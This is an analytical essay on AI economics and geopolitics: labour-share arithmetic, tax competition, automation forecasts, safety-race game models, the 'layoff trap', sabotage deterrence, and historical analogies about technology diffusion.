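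A fall in labour's share of national income can widen inequality even if pay becomes no more unequal and no capital changes hands. Suppose national income is 100, and the best-paid and wealthiest tenth of the population receives 30 percent of labour income and 70 percent of capital income. If the labour share is 60 percent, the top tenth receives 18 from labour and 28 from capital, or 46 in all. If the labour share falls to 40 percent, the top tenth receives 12 from labour and 42 from capital, or 54 in all, which raises its share of national income by eight percentage points.

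The other nine tenths' share falls from 54 to 46 percent, but they would still receive more in total than before if AI also raised national income by more than about 17 percent. The result also depends on who owns the capital. If the top tenth received only 30 percent of capital income, its share of all income would stay at 30 percent whatever happened to the labour share.

Although the arithmetic is certain, the fall in the labour share is a forecast. Dafoe said in his talk that mass displacement depends on AI substituting for labour rather than complementing it. A program that helps a nurse treat more patients may raise her pay, while one that can do her whole job will probably lower it. Dafoe expected substitution to predominate eventually, with human-level AI steadily reducing the labour share.

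### A race to cut taxes

A falling labour share strains government budgets even if no company threatens to leave. Korinek and Lockwood point out in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that rich countries rely heavily on taxing labour income, so their revenue may shrink just when the need for redistribution is greatest. Suppose the government in the example above taxes labour income at 30 percent and capital income at 20 percent. It collects 26 when the labour share is 60 percent, but only 24 when the share is 40 percent. To make up the difference, it would have to raise the capital tax to about 23 percent. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), Korinek and Lockwood conclude that the main burden of taxation will have to move away from labour.

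The race to the bottom that Dafoe feared would make it difficult to tax AI companies to fund welfare. Even the United States and China, which Lee thought could afford generous welfare, might struggle to tax their own leading AI companies if those companies could threaten to leave. Dafoe asked, but did not answer, whether governments could negotiate and enforce a global tax system to escape this problem. Economists have built formal models of such tax competition.

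He also wrote that the race might not happen, because AI assets and markets may be "territorially rooted". A company cannot easily move a data centre or its customers, and its researchers may not want to leave a place where many others in their field work. But it can build its next data centre in another country, and it may be able to report its profits elsewhere without moving anything. Hogarth noted that the effective tax rate of the ten largest multinationals, including Google, Apple and Amazon, had fallen from 34 to 24 percent since 2000. Those figures predate the AI boom and do not show why the rate fell, but they suggest that firms with valuable assets and staff in one place can still reduce their taxes.

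Dafoe thought this economic argument was most relevant while AI brought no strategic military benefit. Once it did, he expected security to dominate economic considerations, or at least shape them heavily. This makes the tax race harder to predict. A government that regards an AI company as a military asset may stop it from moving abroad or selling to a rival, which weakens the company's threat to leave. But it may also be reluctant to tax or regulate the company, for fear of helping the rival. American policy already mixes security and economic reasoning. Aaronson describes limits on China's access to chips, personal data and capital that the US government can defend on security grounds and that also hold back a commercial competitor.

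### The job forecasts behind the argument

How much support workers would need depended on how many lost their jobs, and the forecasts of the time disagreed widely. In a study first circulated in 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk of automation. In 2017, the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that automation would displace 400 million workers worldwide by 2030 in its middle scenario and 800 million in its high one. A 2018 OECD study of 32 countries found that 14 percent of jobs were at high risk and another 32 percent at significant risk.

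Much of the gap between 47 and 14 percent comes from method. Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations, while the OECD researchers used what individual workers reported doing, and people with the same job title often do different things. Both figures are estimates of what machines might be able to do, not forecasts of unemployment, and they leave out whether employers would find automation worthwhile and how many new jobs would appear. The research company Forrester included new jobs in its forecast, and expected automation to eliminate 24.7 million jobs by 2027 and create 14 million.

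CNAS reported these forecasts and took their wide range as a sign that the effects were hard to predict. Combining McKinsey's estimates with American employment data, it also found that workers aged 16 to 24 did the most automatable work. These workers had the most time to retrain, but many needed entry-level jobs to pay for college.

The forecasts mostly treated routine work as the most vulnerable, and Lee thought AI was poorly suited to creativity and planning. That ranking of occupations is now unreliable because models can write software and prove theorems, but this does not show that the largest estimates of how many jobs were vulnerable were right.

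### From lost jobs to conflict

CNAS argued that job displacement could have serious political consequences even if the economy stayed healthy. People who had lost their jobs, or felt newly disadvantaged, would protest. Declining groups such as coal workers would become more radical in demanding an economy that could not come back, and politics would become more polarised. If wealth also went to a shrinking elite, resentment could produce a larger wave of populism and nationalism. That nationalism could lead to international conflict if people blamed other countries for their troubles.

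Any of the steps from job losses to military confrontation might not happen. Displaced workers may find new jobs, or receive enough help to prevent much resentment. Those who are angry may turn against employers and technology companies and demand higher taxes on them, as Dafoe expected people to do with AI monopolies. A populist government may concentrate on problems at home. Even one that blames foreigners can choose tariffs or limits on immigration, which are cheaper and safer than a military confrontation. A series of plausible steps can therefore lead to an unlikely conclusion: if, for illustration, each of four steps had an even chance of following from the one before, all four would happen about one time in sixteen.

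Blame is the hardest link in the argument to test. CNAS wrote that politicians were blaming immigration and trade for losses that machines had partly caused. If that was right, automation could make voters more nationalist without their ever mentioning it, and asking them what worried them would miss the effect. CNAS also wrote that labour instability on this scale had led in the past to turmoil, coups and dangerous nationalism. It gave no examples, although most of the argument's final step, from unrest to conflict, rests on that claim.

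Economic rivalry can also cause conflict without unrest. Dafoe observed that some Americans and Europeans thought China was using its market power to extract technology unfairly from Western firms, and that this was arguably the motive for President Trump's trade war. Companies and officials who fear losing an industry can push for confrontation before AI displaces any workers.

### Six national outcomes

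CNAS described six ways a country might emerge from a wave of automation, depending partly on its government's policies. It gave no probabilities for them.

| Scenario | What happens | Effect on society |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | Gains in productivity far outweigh the harm to workers | Abundance for everyone, including the displaced |
| Rising inequality | Displaced workers may find new jobs, but capital becomes more valuable | The wealthy pull further ahead, which may cause instability |
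| Resource curse | AI creates wealth, as oil does in some countries | Even a universal basic income may fail to make people better off or happier |
| Luddite's revenge | Machines eliminate jobs and no new ones replace them | Mass unemployment, as the machine-breaking Luddites feared in the 19th century |
| Generational dislocation | New jobs need skills that displaced workers lack | Disruption until a generation with the right training takes over |
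| Fall behind | A country resists AI or fails to take advantage of it | Stability, at the cost of growth and competitiveness |

The "Fall behind" scenario connects domestic caution to rivalry, because it is the only scenario that depends on what other countries do. A government that slows automation to protect jobs may avoid unrest at home. But if its rivals do not slow down, their economies grow faster, and they can eventually pay for stronger armed forces. If all the major powers slowed down together, none would fall behind. Each government therefore has a reason to accept more disruption than it would without rivals.

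Rivalry is a weaker reason to adopt AI quickly if the technology spreads fast, because a cautious government can then adopt it later at a lower price. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that any given level of capability soon becomes cheap, but that a country that waits for prices to fall may have less capable AI than its adversaries. A government could also slow automation in offices and factories while letting its armed forces adopt AI quickly, at least until the weaker economy reduced what it could spend on them. Moving fast is also risky because a country going through a generational upheaval may be too divided to use its new wealth well.

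A government could also protect workers without resisting AI, by encouraging companies to automate and using part of the gains to support the people they displace. CNAS discussed a universal basic income, which would give everyone enough money to live on, but did not endorse it. It asked who would pay, and whether guaranteed money would discourage people from looking for new kinds of work. Dafoe's tax race could make this support harder to fund. If AI companies can move their profits abroad, a government may find it cheaper to slow automation than to compensate displaced workers, even though compensation would do less harm to its competitiveness.

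## Mathematical models of races, tax competition and automation

The arguments of 2018 depend on how governments and companies respond to one another. A government may cut a tax because its neighbour has cut one, and a laboratory may skip a safety test because a rival is close behind. Researchers can use mathematical models to work out where such responses lead, once they have specified who chooses what and what each side stands to gain. The models cannot show that real governments face those choices. They are mainly useful for identifying which assumptions a conclusion depends on, and therefore what researchers would need to measure.

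### How a race reduces safety

Dafoe expected that a race would make AI more dangerous because safety work takes time and resources. He cited *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a model in which several teams, either companies or countries, compete to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster and every team gets 0. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 minus its *enmity* towards the winner. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

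Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by *d* and chooses safety *s*, and enmity is *e*.

- If the follower accepts second place, it gets 1 − *e* when the leader's AI works, so on average it gets *s*(1 − *e*).
- If the follower wants to win, it has to make up the lead by reducing its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It then gets 1 if its AI works, so on average it gets almost *s* − *d*.
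- Overtaking is therefore worthwhile if *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader can choose a safety level of up to *d*/*e*, its lead divided by enmity, without tempting the follower to overtake. The maximum level is 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 percent. If enmity is 1, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent.

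| Leader's lead | Disaster risk at enmity 0.1 | At enmity 0.5 | At enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Nobody can measure a real lead or real enmity on these scales, so the percentages are not forecasts. The formula is useful because it shows that the risk depends on the ratio between lead and enmity. For example, rapid diffusion keeps leads short, which makes a race more dangerous. But it also lets the loser enjoy much of the benefit soon afterwards, which makes coming second less harmful and so has the same effect as lower enmity. Rivals' ability to copy each other within months could therefore make the world safer or more dangerous.

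Enmity also harms the rivals themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model in terms of a team's average gain. With a lead of 0.2, the two teams gain an average of 0.3 each when enmity is 0.5 but only 0.1 when it is 1, because success is less likely and the loser values the winner's success less.

More competitors usually increase the risk. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the average risk is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five, because the top two teams are likely to be closer in capability. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favoured merging teams as well as building trust between them.

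### Whether close races are more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowing more about the teams' capabilities could make a race more dangerous. In one example, two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2. If neither team knows any capabilities, even its own, both choose full safety and there is no risk of disaster. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both teams know both capabilities. A team has more reason to cut safety when it knows the race is close than when it does not know where it stands.

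Later work has narrowed this result. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models races whose outcome depends partly on chance. A race is *decisive* in this model if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. When states learn one another's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are close cut safety drastically. On balance, the risk was lower when every state knew all capabilities than when each knew only its own, except in highly decisive races. In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, which is as decisive as a race can be, so its result about information applies to an extreme case.

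A close race can also be less dangerous than an uneven one. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled two states whose technical knowledge grows over time, partly by luck. In each period, a state can deploy a powerful version of the technology, deploy a safer version, or wait until it understands the risks better. When the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. When hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety to have a chance of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

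Stafford and colleagues compare this to a running race. Runners who are level may not risk being caught cheating, and those far behind give up, but a runner slightly behind the leaders may see a shortcut as the only hope. By this reasoning, American controls on chip exports could make China's AI programme more reckless if they left it behind but still able to compete. The controls would be more likely to reduce the risk if they left the programme too far behind to try, or if China did not regard an American victory as a catastrophe.

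Making the technology safer can also increase the risk of disaster in their model. Suppose the most powerful version has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster, and both states refuse to use it. If researchers then reduce the chance to 20 percent and one state decides to deploy it, the risk from that version rises from zero to 20 percent. This is less of a problem between bitter enemies, because they are already willing to deploy dangerous versions, so a safety improvement is more likely to reduce the risk from versions they would use anyway.

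Some experimental evidence supports the idea that the side that is behind in a race acts more recklessly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players chose between safe and unsafe development. They responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Players' general willingness to take risks did not fully explain their choices. The experiment shows that people can react to a race as the models assume, but the players had no advisers, voters or nuclear-armed opponent to consider.

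### A race to cut taxes

Dafoe asked whether governments would compete for AI companies by cutting taxes. A simple model of this competition has two identical countries that share 100 units of capital. If their tax rates are equal, each has 50 units. For every percentage point by which one country's tax rate exceeds the other's, *b* units move to the country with the lower rate. Each country therefore has 50 minus *b* times the difference between its own tax rate and the other's.

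Both governments want as much revenue as possible. If both tax at *t* percent and one of them adds a percentage point, it gains 1 percent of its 50 units of capital, or 0.5. It also loses the *t* percent it was collecting on each of the *b* units that leave. The gain and the loss are equal when *b* × *t* = 50, so both governments settle on a tax of 50/*b* percent. If *b* is 2, the tax is 25 percent and each country collects 12.5. If capital is more mobile and *b* is 5, the tax is 10 percent and each collects only 5.

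If the two governments agreed on a tax of 40 percent, each would collect 20. But when *b* is 2, a country that secretly cut its tax to 32.5 percent would attract 15 units from its neighbour and collect about 21.1 from its 65 units. The neighbour's revenue would fall to 14. Its best reply would be a tax of 28.75 percent, and the two would go on undercutting each other until they were back at 25 percent. The temptation is stronger when *b* is 5, because a country that cut its tax to 30 percent would attract all the capital and collect 30, leaving its neighbour with nothing.

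Competition does not drive the tax to zero in either case. The tax falls further when capital moves more easily, and rivalry over security can either lower or raise it. Suppose each government values the military benefit of having a unit of AI capital at home as much as 5 percentage points of tax on it. When *b* is 2, the tax then falls from 25 to 20 percent, even though capital is no more mobile. If the governments instead restrict where AI companies can invest, lowering *b* from 5 to 2, the tax rises from 10 to 25 percent.

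The example exaggerates the benefits of an agreement because it fixes the total amount of capital, so high taxes cannot discourage investment. It also assumes that all AI capital is equally mobile. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) includes two responses that the example omits. Suppliers provide less AI when a tax reduces their profits, and foreign owners can take part of their after-tax profits abroad. The simulation uses plausible values for both responses because this market has no history of tax changes from which to estimate them. For the same reason, nobody knows *b* for AI, although the argument about a race to the bottom depends on it.

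Governments may be able to choose taxes that are harder to avoid. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies corporate income taxes and taxes on domestic AI infrastructure as especially likely to drive companies abroad. The economist Raghuram Rajan, in Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs* (2026), proposed taxing companies for the AI they use, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. A company would owe the tax no matter where its supplier was based. Rajan acknowledged that payments to foreign suppliers are harder to track, but did not think this problem insoluble. If he is right, governments can fund help for displaced workers without having to attract AI laboratories.

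### Subsidies for national champions

The strategic trade theory behind Dafoe's account of national champions uses similar reasoning. Suppose companies A and B, from different countries, can each enter a market with room for only one. The table gives their profits, and the last column shows what happens if B's government pays B a subsidy of 10 for entering.

| Who enters | A's profit | B's profit without a subsidy | B's profit with a subsidy of 10 |
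|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Only A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Only B | 0 | 100 | 110 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a subsidy, B stays out if it expects A to enter. With a subsidy, B makes money whatever A does, so it enters. A therefore expects to lose 5 by entering and stays out. B earns 110, including 10 from taxpayers, so its country is 100 better off.

If A's government pays the same subsidy, both companies enter and each earns 5, but each country has spent 10 and is 5 worse off. Unlike in tax competition, a government that is certain its rival will pay does best not to, since getting nothing is better than losing 5. Each government therefore has a reason to convince its rival that it will subsidise its own company whatever happens.

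Military rivalry can keep two governments subsidising a business in which both lose money, because each fears for its national security. Suppose each government considers a domestic AI company worth another 10 for its security. If both subsidise, each country now gains 5, whereas it would gain nothing by staying out, so each subsidises regardless of what the other does. Both would still do better on average if the winner were chosen at random, since each would then have an even chance of gaining 110.

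If the profit for a sole supplier were 8 rather than 100, a government would risk a loss of 5 for a gain of 8. Governments also have to guess these numbers. If both companies entered and each lost 15 rather than 5, a subsidy of 10 would not cover B's loss, and A would have no reason to leave. The table also omits customers, who benefit when both companies enter and compete on price, including customers in countries that paid no subsidy.

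### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models automation as an arms race between companies. A company that replaces a worker with AI saves part of her wage, but she then has less to spend, so the companies that sold to her lose revenue. The company that dismissed her keeps the whole saving and bears only a fraction of the lost sales.

One of their numerical examples has seven equal companies. Setting the wage at 100 makes the steps easy to follow.

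- AI does a job for 30, so a company saves 70 on each job it automates.
- The displaced worker recovers 30 of her lost wage through new work or benefits and loses the other 70. She would have spent half of that on the seven companies' products, so together they lose 35 in sales.
- Each company loses 5 of the 35. The company that automated the job is therefore 65 better off, while the seven together gain only 35.
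- Each further job is harder to automate. The cost of fitting AI into a company's work rises by 1 for every additional percent of its jobs, so each company stops at 65 percent. All seven would make the most profit by stopping at 35 percent.

When companies automate 35 percent of jobs, each one's profit per original job is about 6.1 higher than without automation, compared with only 1.6 higher at 65 percent. Workers' total income falls by 24.5 percent at the lower level and 45.5 percent at the higher one. All the companies can foresee this but still automate 65 percent of jobs, because that is each one's best choice whatever the others do. An agreement to stop at 35 percent would be hard to enforce, because companies cannot check how far their rivals have automated.

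The usual remedies help workers without changing this choice. A universal basic income raises sales by the same amount however many jobs a company automates. A tax on profits takes the same proportion at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same. Retraining reduces the problem, because workers who find good new jobs keep spending. A tax of 30 on each automated job would correct the problem entirely, since 30 is the loss that each automated job imposes on the other six companies. In March 2026, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas wrote that only such a tax could do so. They judged each remedy only by whether it corrects this problem.

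Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warned that their remedy, a tax on automation, could push adoption abroad if only one country imposed it, although their model contains no foreign countries. In the example, a tax of 30 reduces the saving on a job from 70 to 40. A company that can move the work to an untaxed country for less than 30 has a reason to do so, and the first country then loses both the job and the tax. They suggested an international agreement or a charge at the border, like those used in carbon policy. The United States currently taxes labour more heavily than machines, at an effective rate of 25.5 percent compared with 5 percent for software and equipment, according to MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026).

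A government may also want too little restraint even if no company can leave. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas calculated that if four of the seven companies act together, they count the 20 in lost sales that fall on them but ignore the 15 that fall on the others, so they automate 50 percent of their jobs. A government that represented those four in a shared world market would make the same choice. National policy would then correct about half of the problem and leave the rest to international agreement.

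The severity of the trap depends mainly on where displaced workers' income goes. In the basic model, the companies' owners spend none of their extra profit on the companies' products, and output does not grow. Rajan expects AI to lower costs and prices, which would raise sales and could create jobs. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also examined AI that raises output, and found that companies automate even more to take customers from one another. But total spending still depends on incomes in that version, which they acknowledged understates what people gain from lower prices. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, companies would automate too little rather than too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely because displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses. They also wrote that displacement had not yet reached the scale at which the trap would be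 visible.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In the race model, a follower can accept second place or cut corners. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, considered a third option, sabotaging the leader's project. They argued that a state racing for dominance through AI endangers everyone if it loses control of its AI, and may be able to subdue its rivals if it keeps control. Its rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project, by secretly interfering with the training of a model or, at the extreme, by bombing data centres. In their view, this threat would deter any state from openly bidding for dominance.

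Hendrycks and colleagues call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. They think the AI powers are already in this position because sabotage is relatively easy. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see what happens in them.

A threat to sabotage a rival's project works only if it is believable. Suppose a government thinks the project has a 10 percent chance of giving the rival dominance, which it would count as a loss of 100, and that sabotage has a 50 percent chance of preventing this. Sabotage is then worth 5 on average, and makes sense only if the expected harm from retaliation is less than 5. If the chance of dominance rises to 80 percent, sabotage is worth 40. The threat therefore becomes most credible shortly before the project succeeds,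 when there may be little time left to carry it out, especially if AI is speeding up its own development.

The historical examples in *Superintelligence Strategy* offer little support for its argument. Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the American government seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries became nuclear powers. Hendrycks and colleagues also wrote that several corporate "AI Manhattan Projects" aimed at superintelligence were already underway. Even if the threat of sabotage was already restraining these projects, it had not stopped companies from starting them.

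Attacks on AI infrastructure are possible. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, cite Iran's targeting of data centres with drones. Their model is a diagram of causes and effects, without numbers, in which each state tries to increase its supply of chips, electricity, water, data and skilled workers and to damage its rival's. Readers can use it to identify where an attacker might strike, but not to determine whether the prospect of attack leads to restraint or to better defences. The Iranian case does not settle this either, because evidence of deterrence would require a government to give up a project for fear of attack.

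Better defences would undermine Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, which requires AI facilities to remain visible and vulnerable. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller described three ways to avert attacks on AI projects: making them unlikely to succeed, threatening retaliation, and offering rivals something that makes peace more attractive. Governments could do the first by hardening and hiding their facilities. Mueller also noted that a victim may not be able to tell who carried out a covert attack, which weakens the threat of retaliation. That makes sabotage less risky and the threat of it more credible. The same uncertainty could also lead a government to blame a rival for an ordinary technical failure.

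### Openness, agreements and the size of the prize

The other essays in the collection disagree partly about quantities that appear in the race models. Sarah Kreps's case for a faster and more open race rests on information. She also thinks AGI could serve as a "cognitive infrastructure" that helps states predict events. The model by Emery-Xu and colleagues supports openness in races where a small lead does not settle the outcome, but it does not support speed. It also concerns technological disasters, while Kreps was mainly concerned with miscalculation between states.

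Miles Brundage, who objected to the speed of the race, expected AI to be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027 and to make cyberattacks and biological attacks much easier to carry out. If the danger grows that fast, the same loss of safety does more harm each year. The 2013 model omits this because it assumes that every disaster is equally bad. Brundage also warned that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

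James Fearon disputed that the prize is so large. If AGI cannot overcome a well-prepared nuclear power, the loser of the race keeps its independence, and a rational government should value coming first less. In the race model, this would have the same effect as lower enmity and allow more safety. Fearon was more worried that AGI would give individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction and the means to undermine societies. Those dangers would remain even if the United States and China stopped racing.

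Rivals would be tempted to break an agreement, as they would with the 40 percent tax. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe proposed a cartel of companies that would make military AI systems recognisable. They expected companies to join because members could charge governments higher prices, avoid exclusion from valuable markets and receive state help with compliance. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, modelled a bargain in which a lagging state gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both gain by continuing, so no outside authority has to enforce the bargain. When the rewards for being ahead are high, however, it works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. The United States and China might therefore be able to make such a bargain only at some stages of their competition.

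### Three risks of racing

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) combined several of these dangers in an argument, made without a formal model, against an American race to AGI. They warned that the United States could lose the race, the race could cause a war, or people could lose control of the AI that won it.

Rendall and colleagues argued that an AI race could lead to war because states have difficulty measuring a rival's AI. Two governments may disagree about who is stronger, and both expect to win. One may have lost part of its command system to a cyberattack without knowing it. A state that is falling behind may hand nuclear decisions to machines, a step with a precedent in the Soviet "dead hand" system. Rendall and colleagues also listed ways in which AGI might reduce conflict, by ending scarcity, monitoring arms agreements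 or helping governments make binding promises. They did not estimate which effects would be larger, so their argument shows that a race could cause a war but not how likely this is.

Reducing one of the three risks can also increase another. Slowing down should reduce the danger of losing control, but it makes a rival more likely to win. Rendall and colleagues respond that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should therefore improve safety on its own as well as through cooperation. Much of their case depends on this judgement about China, because if it is wrong, American restraint could merely change who wins.

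In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader can sometimes hold back without lowering its average payoff. If the lead is again 0.2 and the enmity 0.5, and the leader could publicly bind itself to full safety, the follower could overtake it with a safety level of almost 0.8, because it would have only the lead of 0.2 to make up. The risk of disaster would fall from 60 to about 20 percent. The leader would lose the race, but its average payoff would still be about 0.4, the same as if it had won at the lower safety level. With an enmity of 1, restraint would reduce the risk from 80 to about 20 percent, but the leader would get nothing from its rival's success and would have no reason of its own to hold back.

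## Comparisons with earlier technologies

In several historical cases, the advantage from a new military technology went to someone other than its inventor, whereas in the race models it goes to whoever builds the technology first. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but it was also the best in the world at using battleships. As Horowitz recounts in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, it wanted carriers mainly to launch planes that would spot targets for the battleships' guns. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, used the carrier as a mobile airfield that could attack on its own, and this transformed naval warfare.

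Even a proven idea can be hard to copy. The Soviet Union tried for decades to operate aircraft carriers and failed. By 2018, China's navy had been working on carrier operations for two decades and was only starting to become competent, because launching and recovering aircraft while coordinating with the rest of a fleet is very difficult.

Railways, rifles and the telegraph reached European countries at about the same time in the mid-19th century. Prussia was the first to combine them to move large forces quickly, and other armies then reorganised to do the same. Nobody could keep a lead in the railways themselves, because businesses wanted fast freight and companies built dense networks around the world.

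In 1940 Germany, France and Britain all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft that could support ground troops, but Germany had blitzkrieg, a way of using them together that overwhelmed opponents who had similar equipment. France fell in about six weeks, while Britain, protected by the Channel, had time to learn from the German method. An innovation can therefore decide a war within weeks even if rivals could copy it within a few years, and its rapid spread protects only the countries that survive long enough to adopt it.

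Horowitz calls stealth technology, which makes aircraft hard for radar to detect, an outlier that has been harder to copy than other military technologies of the past few hundred years. It is complex and expensive, and it has no civilian market to give companies elsewhere a reason to develop it.

These cases have different implications for a contest over the best AI model. If AI is like the carrier, the country with the best model may use it only to improve the forces it already has, while a rival with a slightly worse one finds a new way to fight. If it is like the railway, commercial demand will soon give every major power a good enough model. The stealth comparison fits secret military software, such as a battle-management system, better than it fits a commercial model. Because Horowitz chose the cases to illustrate an argument, they show that inventors can lose their advantage but not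 how often they do.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding made a similar argument about economic power in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argued that a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology through its whole economy faster than its rivals do, whoever invented it. In the older view, a country rises by dominating a *leading sector*, a new industry such as chemicals in the late 19th century, and earning near-monopoly profits from it. Drezner, Wei and colleagues reviewed Ding's evidence in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025).

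How widely a country uses AI could matter more than how good its AI is. Suppose one country's AI raises productivity by 30 percent in the firms that use it, but those firms produce only a tenth of national output. National output then rises by 3 percent. If a rival's weaker AI raises productivity by 15 percent in firms that produce half of its national output, its output rises by 7.5 percent.

Ding compared the two accounts in three industrial revolutions.

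| Period | What a leading-sector account stresses | What Ding stresses |
|---|---|---|
| First Industrial Revolution | Textiles and steam engines | Britain's many mechanical and civil engineers, whose associations connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs |
| Late 19th century | Germany's star chemists and its dominance of the chemical industry | The spread of machine tools and basic chemical processes through many American industries |
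| 1980s and 1990s | Japan's dominance of consumer electronics | The wider and faster spread of computers through the American economy |

The Japanese case is important because the two theories predict different results. If leading sectors were decisive, Japan should have overtaken the United States, but it did not. David Kang, one of the reviewers, thought Ding's explanation plausible but argued that Japan was never likely to catch up, whereas China is. Population is one reason to take this objection seriously. Japan had about half as many people as the United States, so it would have needed twice the output per person to match the American economy. China has about four times as many people and could match it with a quarter of the output per person. Japan's failure may therefore be weaker evidence for the diffusion theory than Ding supposed.

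Ding argued that the widespread use of an invention depends on skills. A country's education system has to train both a few world-class researchers and many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to a bank, a farm or a factory. He supplemented the historical cases with a statistical study of software-engineering skills and the spread of computers in a larger group of countries. Applying the theory to AI, he concluded that the United States was better placed than China. China did well on research spending, scientific papers and patents, the measures a leading-sector theorist would count, but it lagged in software-engineering education and in business use of digital technology.

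If Ding is right, a country with the second-best model could overtake the leader by using it more widely, so a government that concentrates on owning the best model has the wrong goal. If the leading-sector view is right, the profits and influence will go to the country whose companies make the best models, and widespread use elsewhere will mostly enrich those companies.

Drezner was persuaded that earlier writers had paid too much attention to leading sectors, but he objected that the theory works only in hindsight, because nobody can use it to forecast a shift in power without first knowing which new technology will prove general-purpose. It also leaves governments little to do, since a shift may begin decades before it shows up in output. He thought the book lacked politics, because diffusion creates losers as well as winners. This last criticism matters for inequality because a country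 that spreads AI quickly through its economy may share the gains more widely than one that relies on a few dominant companies, but it will also disrupt more people's jobs at once. If the losers block adoption, the country loses the advantage Ding describes.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen asked how rival states affect diffusion, which Ding treated mainly as a matter of domestic institutions. The United States controls chip exports to slow China down, and countries need chips to run AI models as well as to build them. A country with excellent engineers could still fall behind in using AI if a rival limited its supply of compute.

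### Electricity and armed forces

Ding and Dafoe had earlier applied this reasoning to war in *Engines of Power* (2021). They argued that a general-purpose technology changes armed forces through many separate uses and through the factories that supply them, and that the largest effects come only after a long delay. They tested the argument on electricity.

Electricity had many military uses, most of them mundane. Searchlights protected forts from night attacks, electric circuits fired a ship's guns together, and radio let a fleet coordinate over long distances. People at the time had expected more dramatic uses, such as electric rays that would destroy whole armies. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever", though warships depended heavily on it a decade later.

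Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55 percent in 1919. Britain entered the First World War with 154 aircraft and was building 30,000 a year by the end. Ding and Dafoe credit cheap electricity for such increases in production, although they cite research that questions how much electrification raised productivity.

Militaries took decades to adopt electrical technology. The first industrial dynamos date from the 1870s, but electrical equipment became standard in the leading navies only shortly before 1914, and in armies and air forces later still. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully. Captains had been used to commanding independently at sea, and senior officers saw radio as a threat to their authority.

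Horowitz suggested that commercially driven AI might narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries. Ding and Dafoe disagreed, comparing AI to electricity. In their view, an army needs more than a dynamo to electrify, because electricity has hundreds of different uses, and only a country with a strong civilian electrical industry can supply the engineers, equipment and repairs they require.

The evidence is a comparison between Britain and Russia. Russia's armed forces built advanced electric mines, and in 1904 they became the first to jam an enemy's radio in combat. But Russia had no leading electrical companies of its own and depended on foreign suppliers for critical components. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read detailed Russian marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners.

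Russia might have done badly because it was poor or its officers disliked new technology. To test this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which have few uses outside war. Russia was much closer to Britain in submarines, with 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, some of them as good as any in the world. The test is clever but imperfect, because submarines were partly electrical and Russia relied on Germany for their engines. Ding and Dafoe also acknowledge that a single case cannot establish a general rule.

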